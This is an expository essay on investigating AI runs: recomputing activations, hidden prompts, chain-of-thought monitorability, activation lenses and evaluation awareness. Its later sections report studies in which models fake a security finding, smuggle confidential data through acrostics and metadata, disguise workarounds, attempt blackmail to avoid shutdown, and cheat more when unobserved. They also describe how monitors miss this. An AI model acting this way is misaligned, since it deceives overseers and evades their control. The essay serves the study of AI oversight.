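Activations are missing from almost every log, partly because of their size. Consider a model with 80 layers in which each layer produces a list of 8,192 numbers per token, and each number takes 2 bytes. Storing one list per layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. A million tokens would need about 1.3 terabytes. At 4 bytes each, the tokens themselves fit into 4 megabytes, about 330,000 times less.

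An investigator can recover activations that nobody stored, because the weights and the tokens determine them. The investigator loads the same weights, feeds in the saved tokens, and reads off the activations as the model recomputes them. This works even though each token was chosen at random, because the randomness affected only which token came next, and the saved sequence already contains the outcome. Since the whole sequence is known, the model can also process many tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The activations behind a word that an agent wrote in March are therefore unrecorded but recoverable, as long as someone still has the tokens and the weights.

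Recomputing the activations requires the same weights that ran, and, as Hagar warned, the model name in a log may not identify them. The problem is worse during training, when the weights change at every step. If a model has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, one copy takes 140 gigabytes and a thousand copies take 140 terabytes, so a developer has good reason to save the weights at only some steps. If an agent did something alarming at a step between two saved copies, an investigator could run the tokens through either copy, but the results would only approximate the original activations.

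An investigator may be able to rebuild the missing version by repeating the training from the last saved copy. This requires the same data in the same order and software that gives the same result each time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists reproducible training among the company's design goals and describes software written to achieve it. DeepSeek wanted reproducibility mainly for debugging and stability, but it could also help investigators.

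The investigator also needs everything the model received. The transcript may omit a system message that the server added, a memory from an earlier conversation or encrypted reasoning. If so, the recomputation still runs without an error, but the activations it produces are not those of the original run.

One way to notice such a mistake is to check whether the model would have produced the saved tokens from these inputs. *DiFR* (2025) develops such a check for customers who want to verify that a provider ran the model they paid for. The customer compares the provider's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model would choose with the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. With the draws fixed, almost every token should match. In tests, after 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model's normal output from that of a copy with its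 weights compressed to 4 bits. If somebody saved the seed from an old run, an investigator could use the same comparison to test whether they have the right weights and context.

### Why the second computation may differ from the first

Even with the right weights and the full context, a model may not produce exactly the same numbers twice. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that language models commonly use. In this format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

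The order changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a provider processes together, and that size changes with demand. Most of the variation in results comes from the batch, according to the summary in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab. A graphics processor that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets identical results every time, according to the post. In one test, the lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to a forum summary of the post. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, it got the same answer every time.

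*CoRun* (2026) calls software batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch or on its position in the batch. Without this property, other customers' requests are an input to the run that a customer cannot save and a transcript doesn't include.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much results can vary by running four models in 12 settings, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so in theory every setting should have produced the same text. For one reasoning model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the settings. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With FP32, a format that uses 32 bits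 per number, both standard deviations fell to zero on those problems, though small differences remained on some other tests.

Such large effects can start with one choice between two words of similar probability. In an example from the same research, a model in one setting gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another setting, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose a different word, which affected everything it wrote afterwards.

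Rounding differences matter most to an investigator who has only the prompt and wants to regenerate a lost answer. Once rounding changes a close choice between tokens, the rest of the new text may bear little resemblance to the original. An investigator who has the saved tokens is in a much better position, because the recomputation uses the tokens the model actually chose and so cannot diverge into different text. The recomputed activations will still contain small errors, and whether these matter depends on the question. Suppose a detector that reads activations raises an alarm for any score above 0.5. If the recomputed score is 0.93, rounding is unlikely to have changed the outcome, but if it is 0.501, the original score may well have been below the threshold.

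Providers can avoid these differences if they accept some loss of speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the first batch-invariant software reduced throughput, the amount of text a system produces per second, by about 61.5%, and that a later version reduced it by about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing repeatable output could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. It suggests that this may be why providers mostly reserve such software for debugging and verification, and proposes a method that slows down only the requests that need repeatable output.

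Newer methods of making output repeatable slow the software less. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its own batch-invariant software as minimal, though this is the developer's assessment. A gap that comes from rounding is therefore contingent if the permitted methods include changing the software.

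To rebuild a past run on ordinary software, an investigator would need to know about the batch and the hardware. The rounding may contain clues. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that small shifts in token probabilities might reveal a provider's hardware, batch size or load. It presents this as a possible attack, but an investigator with saved probabilities could try the same method to recover missing details of a run.

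### When the last useful trace disappears

A contingent gap becomes permanent when the last trace that would differ depending on the answer is gone. Suppose the network log was off when the installation tool in the README task downloaded its program directly, either from the software's publisher or from an attacker. The table lists the traces that might remain, with invented but plausible retention periods.

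| Trace | Would it differ if the server had been different? | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files on the user's computer | Yes | 1 day |
| List of the internet addresses that the office network looked up | Yes | 30 days |
| The publisher's own server log | Yes | 90 days |
| Transcript with the word "installed" | No | 6 years |

After 90 days, the identity of the server is lost, although the company will still have the transcript for almost six more years. The tool would have returned "installed" in either case. An auditor who checks only that the company still has records of the run could easily miss this loss.

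Philosophers of science have argued about how often past events become impossible to reconstruct in this way. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, defends an optimistic view. When a baseball breaks a window, glass scatters across the room, and a few pieces are enough to infer what happened. Anyone who wanted to hide the event would have to remove every piece separately. Events usually leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer them, which Cleland, following the philosopher David Lewis, calls the asymmetry of overdetermination. Scientists who study the past can therefore look for a "smoking gun", a trace that clearly favours one explanation over its rivals.

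OpenAI's audit log did not record the creation of an API key, but engineers could rebuild the entry from traces in other data. They could not recover the name of the person who created the key, because it had been sent to only one place and never arrived.

Digital records are often less independent of each other than pieces of glass. If a dashboard, an archive and a monthly report all take their data from one log, an event missing from the log is missing from all of them. One wrong setting can therefore prevent every copy of a record, while Cleland's burglar has to erase each footprint separately.

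Derek Turner, another philosopher, emphasises the processes that destroy information. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015), he borrows an example from Elliott Sober, in which a ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its starting point cannot be worked out from its final position. A database that overwrites old values loses information in much the same way, which is why OpenAI could rebuild only the latest update to each project. Turner also cites a result by Sober and Mike Steel that, under certain conditions, information about the past decays exponentially. Whether a particular process meets those conditions is an empirical question.

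Turner knows first-hand how hard it is to declare something unknowable. In 2005 and 2007, he predicted that scientists would probably never find out what colour dinosaurs were. In 2008, Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny pigment-containing structures whose shape is related to the pigment's colour. Vinther recalled in The Scientist that everyone had considered the idea a whim. In 2010, other researchers concluded that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* probably had chestnut or reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Scientists still disagree about some other cases, including the wing feathers of *Archaeopteryx*.

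Turner concedes that he lost his bet, but he does not think one success justifies optimism about the past in general. He points out that his judgement had rested on what scientists then knew about fossils, and that such knowledge changes. The melanosomes had been in the rock all along and nobody had thought to use them as evidence of colour, so the discovery did not bring back any information that had been destroyed.

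The formal test shows why truly lost information cannot return. If traces only decay, tomorrow's traces depend entirely on today's, so two runs that have left identical traces by today will still have identical traces tomorrow. An investigator may wrongly believe that a fact is lost, because someone may find a forgotten backup or a new way to read an old file. But if no surviving trace depends on the answer, better analysis cannot recover it.

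A trace can survive after the means of reading it are lost. Once the last copy of a model's weights is gone, no one can recompute its activations from saved tokens. A customer who holds an encrypted block of a model's reasoning cannot read it if the provider has deleted the key. Cleland grants that some traces may be too small, scattered or complicated for anyone to decode. Her argument requires only that such traces exist, but an investigator also needs to be able to read them.

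Turner thinks it would be too cautious to stop predicting what science will never discover. Waiting for a better method would be riskier for an investigator of an AI system than for a paleontologist, because a server log may be gone in 90 days. The feathers Vinther examined had already lasted more than 100 million years.

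## What a language model's text reveals about its internal state

If only the transcript of a run survives, an investigator has every word the model wrote but no record of what happened inside the model as it wrote them. How much the investigator can infer about this depends on whether the transcript includes everything the model received and whether they can also use the model's weights.

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, apply observability, an idea from control engineering, to language models. They half-jokingly call internal states that leave no trace in the output "feelings", but they do not suggest that models are sentient.

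### When the tokens settle the state

In their description, a language model has a window of c tokens. At each step t, the network φ turns the window x(t) into a list of numbers y(t), and a second function π turns those numbers into a token u(t). The window then drops its oldest token and adds the new one:

y(t) = φ(x(t)), u(t) = π(y(t)), x(t+1) = (x₂(t), …, x_c(t), u(t)).

The window is the whole state of the system, because nothing else carries over from one step to the next. Suppose the window holds three tokens and an observer does not know its initial contents.

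| Step | Token the model writes | What the observer knows about the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | ? ? ? |
| 1 | the | ? ? the |
| 2 | file | ? the file |
| 3 | is | the file is |

The first theorem generalises this table. If φ and π are deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, the observer can reconstruct the last t tokens of the window after t steps, and the whole window once t reaches c, because each step drops an unknown token and adds an observed one. The proof uses only the emitted tokens, so it also works when software draws the tokens at random, as long as the observer has those tokens. The observer doesn't need the weights to reconstruct the window, only to compute the activations by running φ on it.

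The theorem is about the current window, and the observer in the table never learns which three tokens the window held at the start. Liu and colleagues add that a record of the full starting context removes this uncertainty too. That case is more useful for today's agents, because a model with a window of 256,000 tokens would otherwise have to write 256,000 tokens to push out everything unknown. The observer also needs the text that agents receive from tools, and a harness such as Codex may replace a long context all at once instead of letting old text slide out one token at a time.

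### Prompts the user cannot see

Most commercial services put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. New tokens never replace it during the conversation, so the theorem's argument fails.

A shop might run its assistant with one of two hidden prompts. The first is "Answer in one sentence." The second adds "If anyone asks about laptops, recommend our own brand." A customer asks when the shop opens, and the assistant answers "We open at nine" under either prompt. The model processes different tokens in the two cases, so its activations differ, but the customer sees the same text. Asking about laptops might expose the difference, but someone who has only the transcript can't go back and ask.

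Liu and colleagues measured how often different hidden prompts produce identical output in two small, older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They placed one of 100 single-token hidden prompts before sentences from a standard dataset, always took the most probable next token, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of prompts with identical output made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. A real system prompt is much longer and probably affects the output more than one token does, so these percentages are weak evidence about current services.

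A well-chosen question can narrow down the possible prompts. When the researchers optimised the user's text to make GPT-2's answers differ as much as possible, the largest group shrank to about ten of the 1,000 candidate prompts. Whether a better question could identify the prompt uniquely is still an open problem.

A hidden prompt may affect only the later part of a model's answer. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden input for LLaMA-2-7B and asked, "Are large language models dangerous?" The model began with the same harmless definition it gave without the input. The next sentence of the ordinary answer described what such models are used for, while the altered answer directed the reader to a link. Constructing such an input took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards and did not change the model's weights. An auditor whose transcript stopped after the definition could not tell whether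 the hidden input was present.

When tokens are sampled at random, every token has some chance of being drawn under every prompt, unless the software excludes improbable ones. The text therefore can't strictly rule out any hidden prompt, though it may make some far more likely than others. This makes the system prompt a structural gap for a user who is allowed to read only the conversation, but a contingent one for an auditor who may ask the provider for the stored context.

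### Vectors in place of words

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without converting it into words. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds a vector of activations back into the model as its next input. Such a vector can carry far more information than a word. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers can hold up to 131,072 bits.

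The second theorem concerns models of this type with linear feedback, u(t) = K·y(t) for some matrix K. Liu and colleagues prove that for some K and some deterministic φ, an observer can determine neither the starting state nor the current one. A toy version is a machine that holds a hidden number, halves it at every step and displays "wait" whenever the number is below 10. It displays "wait" forever whether it started at 4 or at 8. The proof similarly uses a state that never leaves a region where the visible output is constant. It shows that such models can exist, but not that every model with vector feedback hides its state.

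### What the text determines and what it contains

Even if the tokens determine a model's activations, the model may not have written down its reasons. If it did, a careful reader may still miss them.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave one of Anthropic's Claude models the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model completed it with "8". Anyone with the weights can recompute every activation behind that answer from the text. But the word "spider" does not appear in the text, even though their experiments indicate that the model used the concept to get the answer.

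A reader can also miss a reason that is in the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks in which models may try to get around a constraint. Astra often presented its workaround as normal code modularisation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more openly described bypassing the constraint. A second model that read the reasoning to look for cheating did worse with Astra's short chains of thought. OpenAI attributes this mostly to where the second model drew the line between suspicious and innocent text, and partly to Astra's milder wording.

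### How much a model can compute between words

A model can take several steps in sequence before it writes anything. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model wrote only the answer, but they could follow the intermediate results through the network's layers. The number 21 became the most prominent about 71% of the way through, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

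The number of layers in a language model limits how many sequential steps it can compute in one pass, because each layer works on the results of the layer before it and the model has to produce a token after the last one. A calculation that needs more steps must go through written tokens. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a chain of thought to contain the important steps of a long piece of reasoning.

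Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a quantity. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version that a developer can calculate before training begins. They treat the model as a circuit in which each gate combines two 32-bit values into one, and count the gates on the longest path that does not pass through a word. For a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the result is approximately

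depth ≈ L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers each layer produces per token, S the number of tokens in the context, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so 8 numbers take 3 rounds and 8,192 take 13.

A model with 80 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the context adds only 80 steps, while doubling the layers doubles the depth. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the depth is still 6,880, because every longer path goes through words. If it feeds back vectors for 10,000 steps instead, the depth is about 68.8 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with an ordinary chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000.

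The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated an upper limit of 608,016 for its depth if nobody can interpret what passes from one round to the next, and 23,571 if somebody can. The comparable ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has 21,235. DiffusionGemma is therefore either 28.6 times as deep or 1.1 times, and the engineering is the same in both cases. (Engels and colleagues counted with an automatic analyser, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 17,000.)

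Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating material that people can understand. The token still counts as readable even if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. They accept this flaw because the definition lets a developer work out the depth from the design alone. But a low depth does not guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

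The measure became a public issue with Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses a looped transformer, which sends its numbers through the same layers more than once, adding depth with each loop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models OpenAI built just before it, because those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Several safety researchers were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would copy the looping technique and take it further.

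Depth limits the number of steps but does not determine how much a model achieves with them. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing out any reasoning, Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. Extra depth may have contributed, but training can also teach a model to fit more steps of reasoning into a single pass of the same depth.

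### Whether the written reasoning matches the computation

OpenAI's *Safety overview* of Astra (2026) reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. To measure this, OpenAI gave Astra tasks and had a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done. In some tasks, the testers made a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor had to decide whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the method Astra had used or judge whether Astra had cheated. OpenAI then compared the monitor's answers with a grader's and calculated a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

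At most lengths of reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol when it had only the inputs and the chain of thought. It also generally did worse on Astra when it had everything. It did better on Astra when it had only the inputs, actions and outputs, but this did not always mean that Astra was more open. In one task, both models smuggled out confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler hiding places such as acrostics and image metadata.

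Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. More of them were also empty or nearly so. In three sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. Astra never wrote the reasoning missing from the short ones, so an auditor limited to text could not close that part of the gap even with a fuller log.

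In two other sets of tasks, Astra's longer chains of thought remained harder to monitor than Sol's. According to OpenAI, the testers' change shifted the distribution of Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. In one set, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did, so a reader would have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning before it.

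OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought on request, using a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. On question-answering tasks, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

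In one example, the testers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it not to think about the question in its reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. The text did not show the computation that led to the name. However, the question mostly calls for recall, and OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a harder task inside unrelated text. An auditor probably has more reason to trust the chain of thought when the task was too hard for the model to complete without one.

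The cause of the decline is unclear. OpenAI is quite confident that models' improved control over their chain of thought does not come from changes to the architecture, and has found that it correlates with the ability to work without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the lower monitorability. Both could be right, since controlling a chain of thought and leaving things out of it are different behaviours.

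The monitor's lower scores come from tests in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything, although OpenAI's overview describes the findings as largely based on adversarial tests, in which testers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI ran the tests behind the lower scores itself and used one of its own models as the monitor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an outside pilot assessment of the risks from agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it does not provide an independent check on the decline because its assessment period ended on 16 March, more than five months before Astra's release.

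### Reading activations

One model might complete the earlier sentence about the animal that spins webs by working out that the animal is a spider and then recalling how many legs spiders have. Another might have memorised the whole sentence with its ending. Both write "8", so an auditor who has only the text, and doesn't know which model produced it, cannot tell whether the model used the intermediate step "spider". Reading the text more carefully won't help, so the gap is structural.

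An auditor who can use the weights can tell the two models apart by recomputing their activations from the saved tokens, as described earlier, because the activations will differ. The gap can then be closed in principle, but the auditor still needs a way to translate billions of numbers into the word "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues developed such a method, the Jacobian lens. Let h be the activations at some layer for one token. A small change in h affects the final layer, both for that token and for later ones, and calculus gives the size of each effect as a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to obtain one matrix J per layer. They then computed

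scores = softmax(W·norm(J·h)),

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to convert its final activations into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are words that h makes the model more likely to write, now or later, averaged over many contexts. For the unfinished sentence, "spider" appeared in the middle layers.

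A word in such a list might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the activations that corresponds to "spider" with the one for "ant", left the rest unchanged and let the model continue. The answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps in 50 prompts, each with an unwritten intermediate step. The answer matched the new concept in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

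Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This counts against the objection that the "spider" component might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to safety tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 searched some code for a security flaw, found none, and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model wrote any word related to deception.

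In another test, Sonnet 4.5 learned from e-mails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the components for about 30 words such as "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test had therefore been one cause of its good behaviour, though clearly not the only one. The model often wrote that it recognised the test, but an auditor could not have learned from the text alone what it would do if it hadn't.

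### Activations that nobody can interpret

If a gap means that two different runs could leave the same record, saving the activations closes every gap about what the network computed, because different computations produce different activations. An auditor may still not know how to infer the model's reasons from them. Palaeontologists before 2008 similarly had fossil melanosomes but did not know how to use them to infer an animal's colour.

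The Jacobian lens covers a small part of the record. The components it picks out never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also works with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write.

Some computations do not use these components. The researchers gave a model passages with lines of roughly equal width and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines in the right place, which requires some measure of line length, but the lens listed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared, and altering them changed the answer. Altering the same components while the model was continuing a passage did not move the line breaks. An auditor who finds no sign of deception with the lens therefore cannot conclude that there was none.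 Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss well-practised misbehaviour.

A word on the list can be ambiguous. "Fake" appeared both when Opus 4.6 invented the security flaw and when Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated. In the second case, it seems to reflect the model's correct judgement that someone else was deceiving it. An auditor could not tell from the word alone whether the model was deceiving or had noticed that it was being deceived.

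Researchers can test their interpretations on models whose hidden tendencies they already know. Gurnee and colleagues examined one model trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, and another disposed to write malicious code. On ordinary prompts, where the text gave no hint of these tendencies, the lens produced "reward" and "bias" for the first model and "secretly" and "trick" for the second. It is harder to establish whether the lens would work as well for a tendency nobody had planted, because there is no known answer to compare its output with.

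OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating as chains of thought become less informative. Methods for reading activations may improve, and an investigator could apply a method invented in 2028 to a run from 2026 if the activations can still be recomputed.

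## Questions that more logging would not answer

An investigator with a complete record of a run, including every token, activation, file change and network connection, might still be unable to tell whether the agent would have acted differently if it had not read a certain e-mail, or whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching. These questions are about more than the events of one run, so a better log of those events would not settle them. They are therefore the strongest candidates for structural gaps, although an observer with more access can answer several of them at least in part.

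### What the agent would have done otherwise

Suppose an agent reads an e-mail from a supplier and then deletes a customer's database. The customer wants to know whether the e-mail caused the deletion. To find out, an investigator has to compare the run with one in which the e-mail never arrived, but that run never happened.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out this difficulty in general terms. Let Y_t(u) be the outcome if a unit u, such as a person or a run, receives treatment t, and Y_c(u) the outcome if the same unit receives the alternative c. The effect of t on u is

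Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the unit receives either t or c. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Suppose t is the e-mail and an outcome of 1 means that the agent deletes the database. The investigator knows that Y_t(u) = 1, but not whether the agent would have deleted the database without the e-mail. The effect is 0 if it would have and 1 if it would not. *Problem of causal inference* describes this as a missing-data problem, in which at least half the values needed to calculate individual effects are always missing.

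Recording more of what happens cannot supply the missing outcome, because that outcome did not happen. An investigator can still infer it by making assumptions. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This confidence depends on temporal stability (the result does not depend on when the test takes place) and causal transience (an earlier test does not affect a later one). Both assumptions fail for a child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course, because the child cannot go back and take the old course instead.

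In this respect, a language model is more like the switch than the child. Its weights do not change when somebody uses it, and with batch-invariant software the same tokens produce the same scores every time. An investigator who has the weights and the full context can restore the model to its state just before it read the e-mail and let it continue without the e-mail, which nobody could do with a human employee.

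The investigator has to decide what to put in the e-mail's place, because an effect is always relative to some alternative. The e-mail's effect compared with no e-mail may differ from its effect compared with a friendly greeting from the same supplier. The result also depends on chance, because software draws the tokens at random. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 62 of 100 reruns with the e-mail and in 4 of 100 without it. The e-mail then raised the probability of deletion by about 58 percentage points. This is an average effect, which Holland warns can be a poor guide to any single unit. The original run might have been one of the few in which the agent would have deleted the database anyway. Reusing the original random seed would not fully resolve this, because the two contexts give the tokens different probabilities, so the same random number can select different tokens.

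An investigator usually can't restore the outside world to its state on the day of the run. The customer has since added new data, the supplier has changed its website, and a colleague who might have stopped the agent now knows the outcome. Lu (2026) similarly points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that shutting down an agent does not necessarily undo what it has already done to another organisation's systems. An investigator can build an imitation of the supplier's website for the rerun, but its replies are partly guesses. It is therefore fairly easy to study the model's next action after a changed e-mail, but much harder to study the outcome three days later, because every reply from outside depends on another assumption. Snapshots of the database and the website from the day of the run would help, but they would not show how the colleague would have responded.

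### When nothing observes the system

No observation can show how a system behaves when literally nothing observes it. If an instrument could distinguish good conduct from bad in a run, that run would be observed. This gap remains whichever methods are permitted, and more access would not close it.

There is good reason to think that observation by itself makes no difference to a language model. If a monitor leaves the weights, the context and the sampling of tokens unchanged, the model cannot react to it. Lu recommends silent monitoring, in which the monitor collects data through a one-way channel. It never queries the agent, changes the agent's inputs or rewards, or writes its findings where the agent could read them. If the design works, watched runs are a reliable guide to unwatched runs with the same inputs.

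Someone has to check that the monitor doesn't change the agent's inputs. It might slow the computer down or appear in a list of running programs, and Lu warns that an agent may still recognise that it is under observation. The unwatched runs may also have different inputs. If employees switch off logging only for their most sensitive work, watching the agent do routine work won't be enough to learn how it behaves during the sensitive work.

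Evidence of testing or monitoring can affect a model when it appears in the model's context. Researchers can vary this evidence and measure the model's response. They use "evaluation awareness" to mean either a model's ability to recognise a test or the recognition itself.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest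 closed model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older closed models in the study.

The scores depend partly on the method. A set of questions chosen for one model could lower another model's score by up to 0.08. Which model had written the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Conversations written by Claude generally looked more like ordinary use, even to models from other companies.

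*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether a prompt is a test does not reveal whether the model recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't identify a test when asked probably won't do so spontaneously. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

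Researchers with access to activations do not have to ask. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for individual turns in a set of behavioural tests:

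| Sign that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The activations clearly suggested awareness in 6.8% of turns, and the model mentioned it in fewer than one in twenty of those. An auditor with only the text would have missed most of the cases that Anthropic found. About 29% of whole transcripts showed signs of private suspicion.

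### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness would matter little if models behaved the same way with or without it, and the evidence on this is mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with roughly similar situations in anonymised Codex records. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

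All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they might have been expected to behave better when they suspected a test. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered more than recognising it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they assumed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The comparison is approximate, but it suggests that a test can make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

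In other experiments, researchers tell the model directly that someone is testing or monitoring it. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it. The results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

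Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports on a preprint in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues tested ten models, most of them older or smaller than today's best. The models faced everyday dilemmas in which they could either follow a rule or act on a value such as sympathy. When told that someone might monitor their answers, they followed the rule more often, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The models with the largest differences often mentioned that they might be retrained.

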